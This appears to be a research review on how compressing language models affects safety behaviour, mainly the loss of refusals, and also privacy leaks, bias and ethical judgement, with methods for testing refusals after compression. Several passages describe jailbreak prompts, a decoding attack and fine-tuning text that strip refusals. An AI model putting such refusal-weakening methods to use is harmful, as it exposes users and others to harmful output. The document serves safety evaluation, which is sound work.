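*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) recalculated the refusal direction after compressing Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models. A single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model examined. The direction's cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99 after quantization but ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 after pruning.

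They conclude that quantization is safer than pruning because it preserves the direction, but their evidence is weak. They state a compression rate of 50% for every method, which for quantization would mean about 8 bits per weight, a mild setting. They compared attack success rates only for pruned models, so the comparison does not show that the quantized models continued to refuse.

The method may also partly explain the low similarities after pruning. The procedure selects the most effective layer and token position separately for each model, and these usually changed after pruning. In the one pruned model where both stayed the same, the similarity was 0.90.

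Similarity was also a poor guide to behaviour. Two pruned versions of Llama-2-7B were almost equally similar to the original (0.35 and 0.34), but direct harmful requests succeeded 17% of the time on the first and 60% on the second, compared with 16% on the original.

### Recognising danger before answering

*Silent Alarm* examined whether compressed models still recognise dangerous requests. Its method estimates which words a model is ready to use just before it writes its first token, then counts those related to danger and those related to complying. The danger score is the chance that a random dangerous prompt produces more danger words than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 means the model does not distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The compliance score works the same way, and a rise means compliance words have become more common on dangerous prompts relative to harmless ones.

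The study used 313 dangerous prompts and 320 harmless ones with alarming wording. The danger scores hardly changed at 8 bits. The table shows the 4-bit results for the four models that the researchers had not chosen as special cases of safety training.

| Model | Danger score, 16 → 4 bits | Compliance score, 16 → 4 bits | Harmful answers, 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 0.662 → 0.675 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
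| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 0.597 → 0.644 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 0.497 → 0.545 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 0.242 → 0.280 | 6.7% → 5.4% |

Only the smallest model became clearly worse at recognising danger. The compliance score rose in all four models, and *Silent Alarm* calls greater compliance on dangerous prompts the main vulnerability of quantized models. But none of them gave more harmful answers at 4 bits. The higher scores could be an early sign of weakness that stronger attacks would expose, or could reflect a change in how the models word their refusals.

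The 4-bit format was NF4, so the results are mildly encouraging for 4-bit clustering of single weights. They are weak evidence about merging whole channels.

### Why refusals can fall when the direction barely changes

Chhabra and Khalili found that quantization left the refusal direction almost unchanged, but Kadadekar found that refusals fell sharply in some quantized models. Both findings can be true because the first relies on cosine similarity, which measures only where a direction points.

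Cosine similarity between the refusal directions before and after compression does not measure the strength of the refusal signal. Suppose a model refuses when its activation along the refusal direction exceeds 1, and harmful requests usually produce 1.5. If compression shrinks the signal by 40%, it falls to 0.9 and the model answers. The cosine similarity is still 1 because the direction has not changed.

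Averaging can hide damage too. If compression raises the signal by 0.6 for half the harmful requests and lowers it by 0.6 for the other half, the average stays at 1.5. The refusal direction is computed from averages, so it may not change, even though half the requests now fall below the threshold.

Xu and colleagues use a similar model to explain why refusals can collapse suddenly. If m is the distance between a request's signal and the threshold, and s is the typical size of the error along the refusal direction, then:

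probability that the refusal is lost = Φ(−m/s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model loses about 2% of such refusals when the distance is twice the typical error, and about 31% when it is half the typical error. So if most requests lie at a similar distance from the threshold, a small increase in error can remove many refusals at once.

Damage in later layers is another possible cause. Chhabra and Khalili found the refusal directions of the two original 32-layer models at layers 12 and 14. Even if the signal is intact there, the model may not refuse if compression has damaged the later layers that use it. Frank found that layers 30 to 35 of Qwen3-8B made the largest direct contributions to the refusal signal.

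The first output tokens may also determine whether a model refuses. If "I" (as in "I cannot help") has a probability of 52% and "Here" has 48%, a small error can make "Here" more likely, and the model then tends to continue with an answer. When Xu and colleagues compressed the cache of Qwen-2.5-7B to 4 bits, all 465 lost refusals differed from the original reply at the first token. In Mistral-7B, the difference appeared anywhere from the first token to the 31st, so this explanation fits some models better than others.

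An engineer can help separate these explanations by comparing the opening words of the original and clustered models' answers and recording the signal strength along the original model's refusal direction at every layer. A signal that is weak from the start suggests damage in the early layers. A signal that is normal in the middle layers but disappears later suggests damage between those points. If the signal stays normal throughout but the first token changes, the refusal direction doesn't capture everything that affects that token.

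Such measurements can help locate damage, but none has reliably predicted how many refusals a model will lose. A more direct method is to scan the model layer by layer, as with perplexity, but count lost refusals instead. Xu and colleagues did this with a 3-bit cache and found that compressing the first layer alone removed 68.8% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals. In Yi-1.5-9B the most sensitive layer was the 32nd of 48, so protecting only the early layers would have missed it.

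The effects of compressing separate layers do not simply add up. Compressing the cache in Mistral-7B's first four layers removed 81.6% of its refusals on a small set of prompts, but compressing it in all 32 layers removed only 60.5%. Finding out how many refusals remain therefore requires testing the finished model.

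## Testing refusals after compression

Researchers disagree about how many refusals survive compression. In one study, a 2-bit codebook model gave almost as many safe answers as the original, while in another, a 4-bit model lost more than two thirds of its refusals. Differences in prompts, software and scoring may explain much of this gap, so the design of a refusal test can affect the result as much as the compression method does.

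### Codebook models at 2 bits

Kharinaev and colleagues ran the closest tests to channel clustering, on compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. The Llama model had gone through safety training, while they describe the Mistral model as unaligned. They used two uniform methods (AWQ and QUIK, both at 4 bits) and two codebook methods (QuIP# at 4 and 2 bits, and AQLM at 2 bits).

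Their prompts came from XSafety, which covers 14 kinds of risk. Many of these prompts were vague, so for each one the researchers asked GPT-4o ten times to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to deflect or refuse. They dropped prompts that averaged below 50, then removed other poor ones by hand. This left 1,067 English prompts, which they called OpenSafetyMini. A separate model, Gemma 2 27B, judged the answers. The table also gives accuracy on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

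| Version | Llama, safe answers | Llama, SafetyBench | Mistral, safe answers | Mistral, SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 93.06% | 73.9% | 84.82% | 68.7% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.50% | 72.5% | 83.13% | 68.8% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.25% | 74.6% | 76.38% | 62.2% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.44% | 63.3% | 79.48% | 65.9% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.25% | 54.7% | 70.10% | 60.6% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.03% | 59.8% | 77.88% | 65.9% |

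With 2-bit AQLM, Llama's share of safe answers fell by 4 percentage points, or 43 answers out of 1,067. With 2-bit QuIP#, it fell by about 9 points. Mistral started lower and lost more, about 7 points with AQLM and 15 with QuIP#. In both models, the loss with QuIP# was roughly twice the loss with AQLM at the same nominal size, so a channel-clustered model could easily fall outside the range of these two methods.

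Kharinaev and colleagues conclude that codebook methods give the safest results at 2 bits, but they tested no other kind of method at 2 bits, so their data cannot support that ranking. Surprisingly, the 4-bit QuIP# version of Llama gave barely more safe answers than the 2-bit version. Halving the bits normally does visible harm, so something specific to the 4-bit version may have lowered its score.

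Five linguists also rated the answers of four Llama versions. With 2-bit QuIP#, the share of safe answers fell from 90.59% to 78.81%. About half of this fall came from unsafe answers, which rose from 7.36% to 13.45%, and nearly all the rest came from gibberish and repeated text. Counting every answer that was not safe as harmful would have almost doubled the reported increase in harm.

Gemma's judgements agreed with the human labels 92% of the time but understated the loss of safety. The share of answers Gemma rated as safe was higher than the linguists' share by 2.5 points for the original model and by 5.4 points for the 2-bit QuIP# model. Gemma may also have understated the 4-point loss with AQLM, which the linguists did not rate.

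A tester who relied on SafetyBench's multiple-choice scores would have rated Llama as more damaged than Mistral by 2-bit AQLM, although Mistral's share of safe answers fell further. Llama lost 14 points on SafetyBench but only 4 points in its share of safe answers, while Mistral lost 3 points on SafetyBench and 7 in its share of safe answers.

### Training on sample text during compression

Some compression methods train the model on sample text, and this text can change refusals more than the number of bits does. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct and measured attack success on AdvBench. For the methods that train on sample text, including AQLM, they used three sets of ten examples: ordinary conversations, non-toxic examples that taught the model to obey, and harmful requests paired with harmful answers.

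Before compression, harmful requests succeeded against the Llama model 0.3% of the time. The table shows the rates after compression and the rates for an uncompressed model trained on the same kind of text.

| Version | Ordinary conversations | Obedience examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed but trained | Not reported | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| AQLM, 8 bits | 17.1% | 73.3% | 75.3% |
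| AQLM, 4 bits | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |

Most of the damage in the last two columns came from the training text, since the uncompressed model also lost most of its resistance in one case and half in the other. Gemma followed the same pattern. Its rate rose from 9.2% to 25.3% with 4-bit AQLM and ordinary conversations, and to 69.9% and 55.4% with the other two texts.

Compression may not be the main cause of the rise from 0.3% to 18.5% with ordinary conversations, because the 8-bit model did almost as badly. Compression to 8 bits normally changes little, and Kadadekar found that it moved refusals by at most 2.6 points in four other models. Training on the conversations could contribute to the rise, but it can't explain the 10.5% that Chen and colleagues report for 8-bit AWQ, which involves no such training. The original model may therefore have faced an easier test, for example one with a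 different system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The compressed models were tested with a system prompt instructing them always to carry out the user's instructions.

Comparisons between the compressed versions are more reliable. With ordinary conversations as the sample text, AQLM's attack success rate rose from 18.5% at 4 bits to 28.6% at 3 bits and 40.1% at 2 bits. Low precision seems to weaken refusals in this model, and much more than in the tests of Llama 3.1.

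For their main AWQ results, Chen and colleagues used a "decoding attack", which varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They generated 49 answers to each request and used GPT-4 to select the highest-scoring one. With 4-bit AWQ, this attack succeeded up to 42.4% of the time on Llama. It also succeeded 25.1% of the time on the uncompressed model with the same settings, so compression added about 17 points. With other settings, compression added between 4.5 and 16.8 points.

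For a clustered model, these results matter most if the low-rank correction is trained, because ten bad examples in its training text could weaken refusals more than the clustering does.

### An audit of 51 models and formats

Kadadekar audited 51 combinations of model and compression format to find out whether an engineer can skip safety tests when a compressed model still writes well. The six models have between one and eight billion weights: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Phi-2, and Mistral 7B. The formats are GGUF at up to seven levels of precision, and AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits. All three are forms of uniform quantization.

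Quality tests used 735 prompts for tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code. The main quality score was BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference text. Safety tests used 468 prompts, including 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 120 jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. The refusal score appears to combine these 220 prompts, because every loss in the table below is a multiple of 1/220.

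Kadadekar flagged a compressed model when its scores crossed one of these thresholds:

- Hidden danger: quality fell by no more than 2 points, but refusals fell by at least 10.
- Near-hidden danger: quality fell by no more than 5 points, but refusals fell by at least 10.
- Over-refusal: quality fell by at least 5 points and refusals rose by at least 5.
- Measurement divergence: two ways of counting refusals differed by at least 20 points.

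Nine combinations met the definition of hidden danger, and one was near-hidden. Q3_K_S and Q2_K are GGUF formats with about 3.5 and 2.5 bits per weight.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
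| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K (near-hidden) | −2.12 | −11.36 |

AWQ and GPTQ account for seven of the nine hidden-danger cases, although they make up only 11 of the 51 combinations. No GGUF version with more than 4 bits per weight was a hidden-danger case. At Q5_K_M, with about 5.5 bits per weight, refusals changed by at most 2.73 points in any model when another model judged the answers.

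Kadadekar also compared quality and safety scores within each model. For all 36 pairs of measures, the relationship was positive in some models and negative in others. About 97% of pairs would split this way by chance even if quality and safety were unrelated and the sign of the relationship in each of the six models were random. The result shows that quality is an unreliable guide to safety, but not that the two move in opposite directions in particular models.

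### How firm the ten cases are

The refusal losses in the table come from keyword matching, which searches an answer for phrases such as "I cannot". A model judge evaluates the whole answer and often detects refusals that keyword matching misses. In Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a companion to the audit, the worst case lost 68 points by keyword matching and 44 by the model judge, which is about a third less but still severe.

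In other cases the scoring method changes the conclusion. At Q3_K_S, the judge-scored refusal rate changed by at most 8.18 points in any model, so the Llama case at that level would fall below the 10-point threshold. For 4-bit Mistral 7B in GGUF format, the audit found a 65-point gap between the keyword and judge scores. Keyword matching missed most of this model's refusals, so small changes in its keyword score are hard to interpret.

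Banterhearts also estimated that the tests could reliably detect only changes of 18.3 points or more. Five of the ten cases exceed this, all of them AWQ or GPTQ versions of models with about three billion weights or fewer.

Those five cases have another weakness. According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), the report behind the audit, the GGUF files ran in the Ollama program, while the AWQ and GPTQ models ran in the Transformers library. The uncompressed baselines are listed among the GGUF files, so comparing an AWQ model with its baseline seems to change the software as well as the weights. Programs can differ in their chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. Without the right template, a chat model may continue the user's text instead of answering it, and so refuse less, even if its weights are intact.

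The quality scores give some reason to suspect this. Compressing Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits should not raise its BERTScore by 8 points. Banterhearts attributes the rise to the model complying with harmful prompts and writing longer answers. But the quality tests used ordinary tasks, so compliance with harmful requests cannot explain the rise. A change in software or template could affect both quality and refusals. Running the uncompressed model in Transformers with the same prompts would show whether it did.

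The audit is still good evidence that quality tests can't replace safety tests, but the largest losses of refusals it reports are much weaker evidence that AWQ and GPTQ themselves remove refusals.

### Internal measurements and a screening test

Kadadekar tested whether any of four internal measurements could identify the dangerous models without a refusal test. The measurements covered the 17 uncompressed, AWQ and GPTQ versions that ran in Transformers.

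| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the first token of an answer | No difference between dangerous and other models |
| Angle of the refusal direction | Cosine similarity above 0.97 in every compressed model |
| Changes in the model's confidence | No useful relationship |
| Error in safety-related neurons | 1.39 times the error in other neurons, but about equally so in dangerous and other models |

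The last measurement used the 5% of neurons in each tested layer that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Compression damaged these neurons more, but the damage did not predict which models would stop refusing. The result for the refusal direction fits the earlier finding that this direction can stay the same while refusals fall. The comparison covered only 17 versions, so it could have missed a moderate relationship.

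The wording of refusals was more informative. Models that lost refusals also tended to lose their stock openings, and the refusals that remained were longer and more varied. Kadadekar combined four such changes into a score called the Refusal Template Stability Index:

score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ is the size of the change in one of four measures, scaled from 0 to 1 across the audit. The measures are the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, the variety of openings and the average length of a refusal. Each weight w is proportional to how closely that change tracked the loss of refusals. For the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 34 points, refusals became 68 tokens longer on average, and the score was 0.43.

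With a cut-off of 0.10, the index flagged all ten cases and classed 23 of the 45 compressed models as low risk. It did equally well when Kadadekar left out one model version at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and scored the missing one. However, this check did not test the choice of features or the cut-off on new data. The share of distinct openings alone caught nine of the ten cases, so most of the index's benefit comes from that one measure.

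The index also saves little work, because an engineer has to send harmful requests to both versions and collect their refusals to calculate it. A judge could then count those refusals directly. A sudden change in wording is still a useful sign that keyword scores have become unreliable.

### A study that found little harm

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a much more reassuring result. They tested nine models from six families at full precision, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ, using six temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 answers from 161 configurations.

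Compression to 4 bits lowered the attack success rate or left it unchanged in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety before compression. Its rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Temperature had a larger effect on consistency. In vulnerable models, the measure of how often decisions changed reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where average attack success had shifted only modestly. The combined effect of compression and high temperature was mostly no larger than the sum of their separate effects.

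Both this study and the audit tested 4-bit AWQ, so the format alone cannot explain why their results differ. Model size may explain some of the difference. The five largest losses in the audit and the clearest loss in the study by Prasad and Pal were all in models with about three billion weights or fewer. But weak safety before compression is not the common factor, since Llama 3.2 1B refused 93.6% of the audit's requests at full precision.

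Two AWQ versions of the same model can also differ, because the engineer chooses the calibration text and how many weights share a scale, and either choice can change which errors remain. GPTQ results are harder to compare because Prasad and Pal used GPTQ only at 8 bits, while the audit used it at 4 bits.

Scoring accounts for only part of the gap, because the judge's scores also show a loss of 44 points in the worst audit case. The prompts may also contribute, since more than half of those in the audit's refusal score appear to be jailbreaks, which may push a weakened model into answering when a plain request would not. Sampling is a less likely explanation, since Prasad and Pal tested several temperatures, including 0, and found that temperature changed average attack success only modestly.

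The change of software in the audit is the most important untested explanation. For 4-bit AWQ, the study by Prasad and Pal is probably the better guide, because it used far more answers and a panel of judges. However, it gives no direct evidence about merging channels, and its result for SmolLM3-3B shows that a usually harmless method can double attack success in one model.

### How to run a refusal test

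The original and compressed models should run in the same software, with the same chat template, system prompt and length limit. If the compressed model needs special software, the engineer can rebuild its full matrices and load them in place of the original ones. SWSC makes this easy because it already rebuilds each matrix when the model loads.

The engineer should also run the original model twice, because its answers can change after a restart or with a different batch size (the number of prompts the software processes together). Any difference between the two runs is noise, and a difference of similar size after compression is not evidence of damage.

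Prompts near the boundary of refusal are the most useful for detecting damage from compression. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports on compressed versions of two models that answer by choosing between options. One of the original models gave its top choice a probability below 70% on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the decisions that changed, depending on the format. Among 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident, one 4-bit version changed only 11 decisions. These were not refusal tests, but the same pattern would explain why a test set of blatant requests can miss damage. AWQ reduced Llama 3.1's rate of safe answers by only 0.6 points on the full XSafety set, compared with 3.6 on OpenSafetyMini.

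A useful test set combines plain harmful requests, borderline ones and jailbreaks. It also needs harmless prompts with alarming wording to check for over-refusal, and *Silent Alarm* cites test sets built for this purpose. When attack success falls after compression, as it did in some of the models Prasad and Pal tested, harmless prompts help show whether the model has become more cautious about everything.

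The model should write full answers, not choose from a list. It should answer each prompt several times at the temperature users will have, and once at temperature 0. If a model complies with a request one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing this, while five runs have a 33% chance. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which used 876 harmful prompts, the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

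The effect of temperature on safety depends on the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always made Llama-based models more harmful on average, but had no clear effect on Mistral-based ones. A high temperature can also make a model look safer. *The Instability of Safety* found the lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, at temperature 1, and suggests that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to be useful.

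Gibberish therefore needs its own label. Kharinaev and colleagues had their judge check whether an answer was coherent, meaningful, clear, in the right language, relevant and free of repetition. The judge labelled an answer an error if it failed any of these checks, and otherwise labelled it safe, unsafe or ambiguous. The judge also received a definition of unsafe content for each of the 14 kinds of risk, because a single general prompt had not worked across all of them. A refusal test should also divide safe answers into refusals and harmless replies.

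Keyword matching detects refusals reliably only when they keep their usual wording. Chen and colleagues scored the same 4-bit Llama-2 model at 42.4% attack success with text matching and 41.5% with a trained classifier. But for the GPTQ version of Phi-2, Banterhearts found a refusal rate of 3.2% by keywords and 41.9% by a model judge. The two methods differed by more than 20 points in 23 of the 51 combinations in the Banterhearts audit. Compression can change how a model phrases its refusals, so a drop in the refusal rate measured by keywords may reflect only a change of wording.

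A second judge helps catch the first one's mistakes. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers that Gemma 3 12B had already judged. Their labels matched on 91.1% of the AdvBench answers, and none of the ten cases changed category. Sonnet was stricter about answers that gave harmful content after a disclaimer. Two model judges can still make the same mistakes, so people should read the answers on which they disagree and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which model wrote them. The linguists who rated the Llama answers also disagreed at times, with an agreement score of 0.623 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

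The engineer should compare results prompt by prompt. Suppose the original model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and the compressed one refuses 76, of which 8 are new refusals. The refusal rate has fallen by 4 points, but the model has lost 12 of the original 80 refusals, or 15%. The measure that Xu and colleagues used for compressed caches is the share of original refusals that became answers. It excludes requests that the original model answered; including them would make the loss look smaller. If 5 of the 12 lost refusals turned into gibberish, only the other 7 count, and the share is 7 of 80, or 8.75%. The engineer should report the gibberish and the 8 new refusals separately, then make the same comparison for the harmless prompts.

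## Testing bias, privacy, truthfulness and ethical judgement

Counting only how often a compressed model refuses can miss an increase in privacy leaks. *Decomposed Trust* gave Llama-2 13B personal details in a conversation, showed it examples of declining to reveal such details, and then asked for them. The uncompressed model declined 49.3% of the time and disclosed the details 3.3% of the time. After low-rank factorization, it declined 49.0% of the time and disclosed them 23.6% of the time.

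### Personal details and memorised text

*Decomposed Trust* is the closest evidence on what happens when compression discards small singular values. It tests three factorization methods on Llama-2 13B. SVD keeps the strongest directions of each matrix, FWSVD also accounts for how important each weight is, and BASEL tries to keep the directions that carry relevant meaning. The table shows how often each version disclosed personal details. The first column gives the sum of the kept singular values as a percentage of the sum of all of them.

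| Version | No examples | Examples of declining | Examples of disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.7% | 3.3% | 33.5% |
| SVD, 70% | 47.3% | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| FWSVD, 70% | 26.3% | 13.3% | 34.3% |
| BASEL, 70% | 42.0% | 21.4% | 30.9% |
| SVD, 50% | 56.6% | 29.2% | 29.5% |
| FWSVD, 50% | 49.2% | 25.1% | 29.5% |
| BASEL, 50% | 42.4% | 27.3% | 32.6% |

Compression increased disclosures about fourfold or more, except when the prompt contained examples of disclosing. With those examples, the original model already disclosed a third of the details, and compression made little difference.

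The researchers explain the leaks as a loss of refusal. Suppose v is the refusal direction, and λₖ is the size of its component along the kth output direction of a matrix. A factorization that keeps r directions can no longer produce part of v, and the squared length of that part is:

Σ λₖ², summed over all k > r

This sum can only grow as r shrinks. The arithmetic is correct but doesn't explain the results well, because the researchers compressed the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training. With no examples in the prompt, it declined only 2.4% of requests before compression, so lost refusals cannot explain a rise of 21 to 51 points. The uncompressed 7B model declined just 0.4% of requests in the same test, yet disclosed nothing. Something other than refusal kept disclosures low, perhaps a tendency not to answer the question. The leaks are a good reason to test a compressed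 chat model for the same fault, but they do not show how large the fault would be.

Memorised training text is a separate privacy risk. To measure it, the researchers gave the models the 200 tokens that precede an email address in the Enron emails, a public collection that often appears in training data. Their leakage rate averages how often a model recovers the full address, the username and the domain. It fell from 3.99% to between 0.002% and 0.79% when they kept 70% of the singular values. The starting figure is probably too high, since another table lists 1.91% for the original model and 3.99% for a version tuned on mathematics. Leakage still fell if the lower figure is correct. In Qwen-2.5 7B, SVD cut it from 0.44% to 0.003%.

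These compressed models almost never refused to give an address. They leaked less private information because they had memorised less, which is good for privacy but suggests they may also have lost rare facts.

### Ethical judgement, fairness and adversarial robustness

In the ethics test, the model judges whether an action described in a sentence or two is wrong. Without examples, the original Llama-2 13B scored 52.9%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The compressed versions scored 38 to 42% with 70% of the singular values kept, and about 13% with half kept.

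A score of 13% on a two-choice question is strange because, if the model had always answered, reversing its answers would give 87%, far better than the original model's score. The researchers say they scored only definite answers, but unusable answers were probably counted as wrong. With worked examples in the prompt, which also show the model how to answer, the original scored 63.1% and the three 70% versions scored 60.4%, 64.8% and 77.2%. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from the model losing its ability to answer in the required form rather than from worse moral judgement.

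In the fairness test, the models predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. One measure is the gap between groups in how often the model predicts a high income, and the other is the difference in error patterns between groups. Both were close to zero in the original model (0.01 and 0.05 points). SVD at 70% raised them to 2.0 and 4.7, while BASEL at 50% left them almost unchanged. A model that predicts a low income for everyone has no gap, so near-zero gaps in a base model do not show that it judges fairly. The researchers list the gaps without the accuracy. A wider gap could mean that the compressed model had become unfair or only that its answers had begun to vary.

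The reported gains in adversarial robustness have a similar weakness. Robustness is measured by how much accuracy a model loses when questions are reworded to mislead it. With 70% of the singular values kept, this loss shrank in seven of nine comparisons on Llama-2. In Qwen-2.5 7B, SVD at 50% cut the loss from 63.4 points to 0.02 on a test of recognising duplicate questions. A model that only guesses would also show no loss, because its accuracy is already at chance. Without the accuracy on unaltered questions, these figures don't show whether compression made the models more robust or broke them.

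### Why correcting an error should do less harm

After factorization, an input that points along a discarded direction produces no output from that matrix. A low-rank correction is instead added to the clustered matrix, so the model keeps whatever response the clusters preserved. The largest dropped singular value, which limits the worst error, then comes from the compression error rather than the original matrix, and is usually much smaller if clustering kept most of the matrix.

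The advantage is clearest for single-weight clustering and codebooks. Channel clustering, like factorization, limits the number of independent directions in a matrix. With 256 clusters and a rank-128 correction, the limit is 384. The best rank-384 factorization would be at least as close to the original matrix, although it would use 3 bits per weight instead of 2. The leaks of personal details are therefore a more relevant warning for a channel-clustered model than for a codebook model.

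### Stereotypes in multiple-choice answers

The most common bias test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). A typical item describes a man and a woman at an engineering event and asks which one is the engineer. If the text does not reveal this, the correct answer is "unknown", and choosing the man suggests a stereotype. Other items state that the woman is the engineer, so "unknown" is wrong.

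*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) used 12,148 ambiguous items. It tested three models at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits with uniform quantization and ran every item five times. The table covers only items on which the original model never chose the stereotype, and shows the share on which the quantized model chose it at least once.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
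|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83.3% |

Perplexity rose more in Qwen than in Mistral, but Qwen developed far fewer new stereotypes, so ranking these models by perplexity would have put them in the wrong order for bias. At 4 bits, perplexity rose by 2.8 to 10.5%, although the paper's abstract gives the rise as below 3%.

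Items that start with no stereotyped answers can only get worse, so the table overstates the overall change. On items where the original model nearly always chose the stereotype, the 3-bit models chose it 71% of the time, down from 96%. Across all items, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. These overall changes are still substantial, and the tiny shifts at 8 bits suggest that random variation between runs explains little of them.

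Other models change in the opposite direction. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) tested 50 quantized versions of models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 families on both kinds of item. Biased answers fell in 26 versions, but 20 of those also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. In one 8-bit version of SmolLM2 1.7B, biased answers fell by 15 points and needless "unknown" answers rose by 16, while accuracy barely changed (43.3% to 42.9%). A test that used only ambiguous items would have counted this evasiveness as an improvement.

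The measured change in bias also depends on the wording of the prompt. Paxton and colleagues tested 50 quantized models with five versions of the instructions, and the share of biased answers moved in the same direction under all five in only 14 models. Chance alone would produce about three such models, so some of the effects are real, but a result from a single prompt is unreliable.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, built PostTrainingBiasBench from 13 existing bias datasets and used it to compare ten models with 50 quantized versions. Even when the total bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased. Answers the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. At 8 bits, about 2% of the total scores changed significantly,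 compared with 9 to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

The effect also varied between groups. In one quantized model, biased answers about short people fell by 14.1%, and in another, biased answers about men rose by 18.6%. These were Qwen 2.5 models with 14 billion and 0.5 billion weights, although the paper presents the results as a contrast within one model. They are the largest swings among many combinations of group, model and format, so a typical change is much smaller. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization generally changed the stereotype results for each subgroup by less than 3%. Across 13 benchmarks, quantization could reduce toxic output and tended to increase stereotypes slightly.

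Rath and Maliakkal's BBQ scores are not comparable with those of Hua and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Rath and Maliakkal had the models write the letter of an answer. Hua and colleagues calculated the probability of the words in each option and picked the most likely option after adjusting for length. "Unknown" had almost no chance of being picked this way, whereas the uncompressed models that wrote letters chose it about three quarters of the time. Only the first method tests what a model writes, which is all that users see.

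An early study, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024), covered quantized and pruned versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. In their review of earlier work, Hua and colleagues list it as finding no effect of quantization on its two bias datasets, the census income task and a test of toxic completions. Their own results show that a model's answers can change even when its score does not. *Decomposed Trust* extended the same kind of audit to factorization.

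### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara compared short-form tests with two longer writing tasks. In the first, the model responds to requests in eight languages where it could introduce a stereotype unprompted. In the second, it continues an article that has a biased opening. The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B. An AI model from another company judged the open-ended answers.

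| Measure | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Correct on ambiguous BBQ items | 95.9% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 88.1% |
| Endorses a stereotype, eight languages | 29.5% | 30.5% | 31.9% | 31.3% |
| Endorses a stereotype, continued article | 7.8% | 9.0% | 10.3% | 29.8% |

An earlier version of the paper reported that the rate of stereotyped answers in the eight-language test rose from about 24% at 4 bits to 27% at lower precision. In the revised figures, the rate was 1.8 points higher at 1.1 bits than at 16 bits, but the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to +4.8 and a second judge found a decrease of the same size, so these figures do not establish a rise. The overall rate matters more to users than the change, since nearly three in ten answers endorsed a stereotype before any compression.

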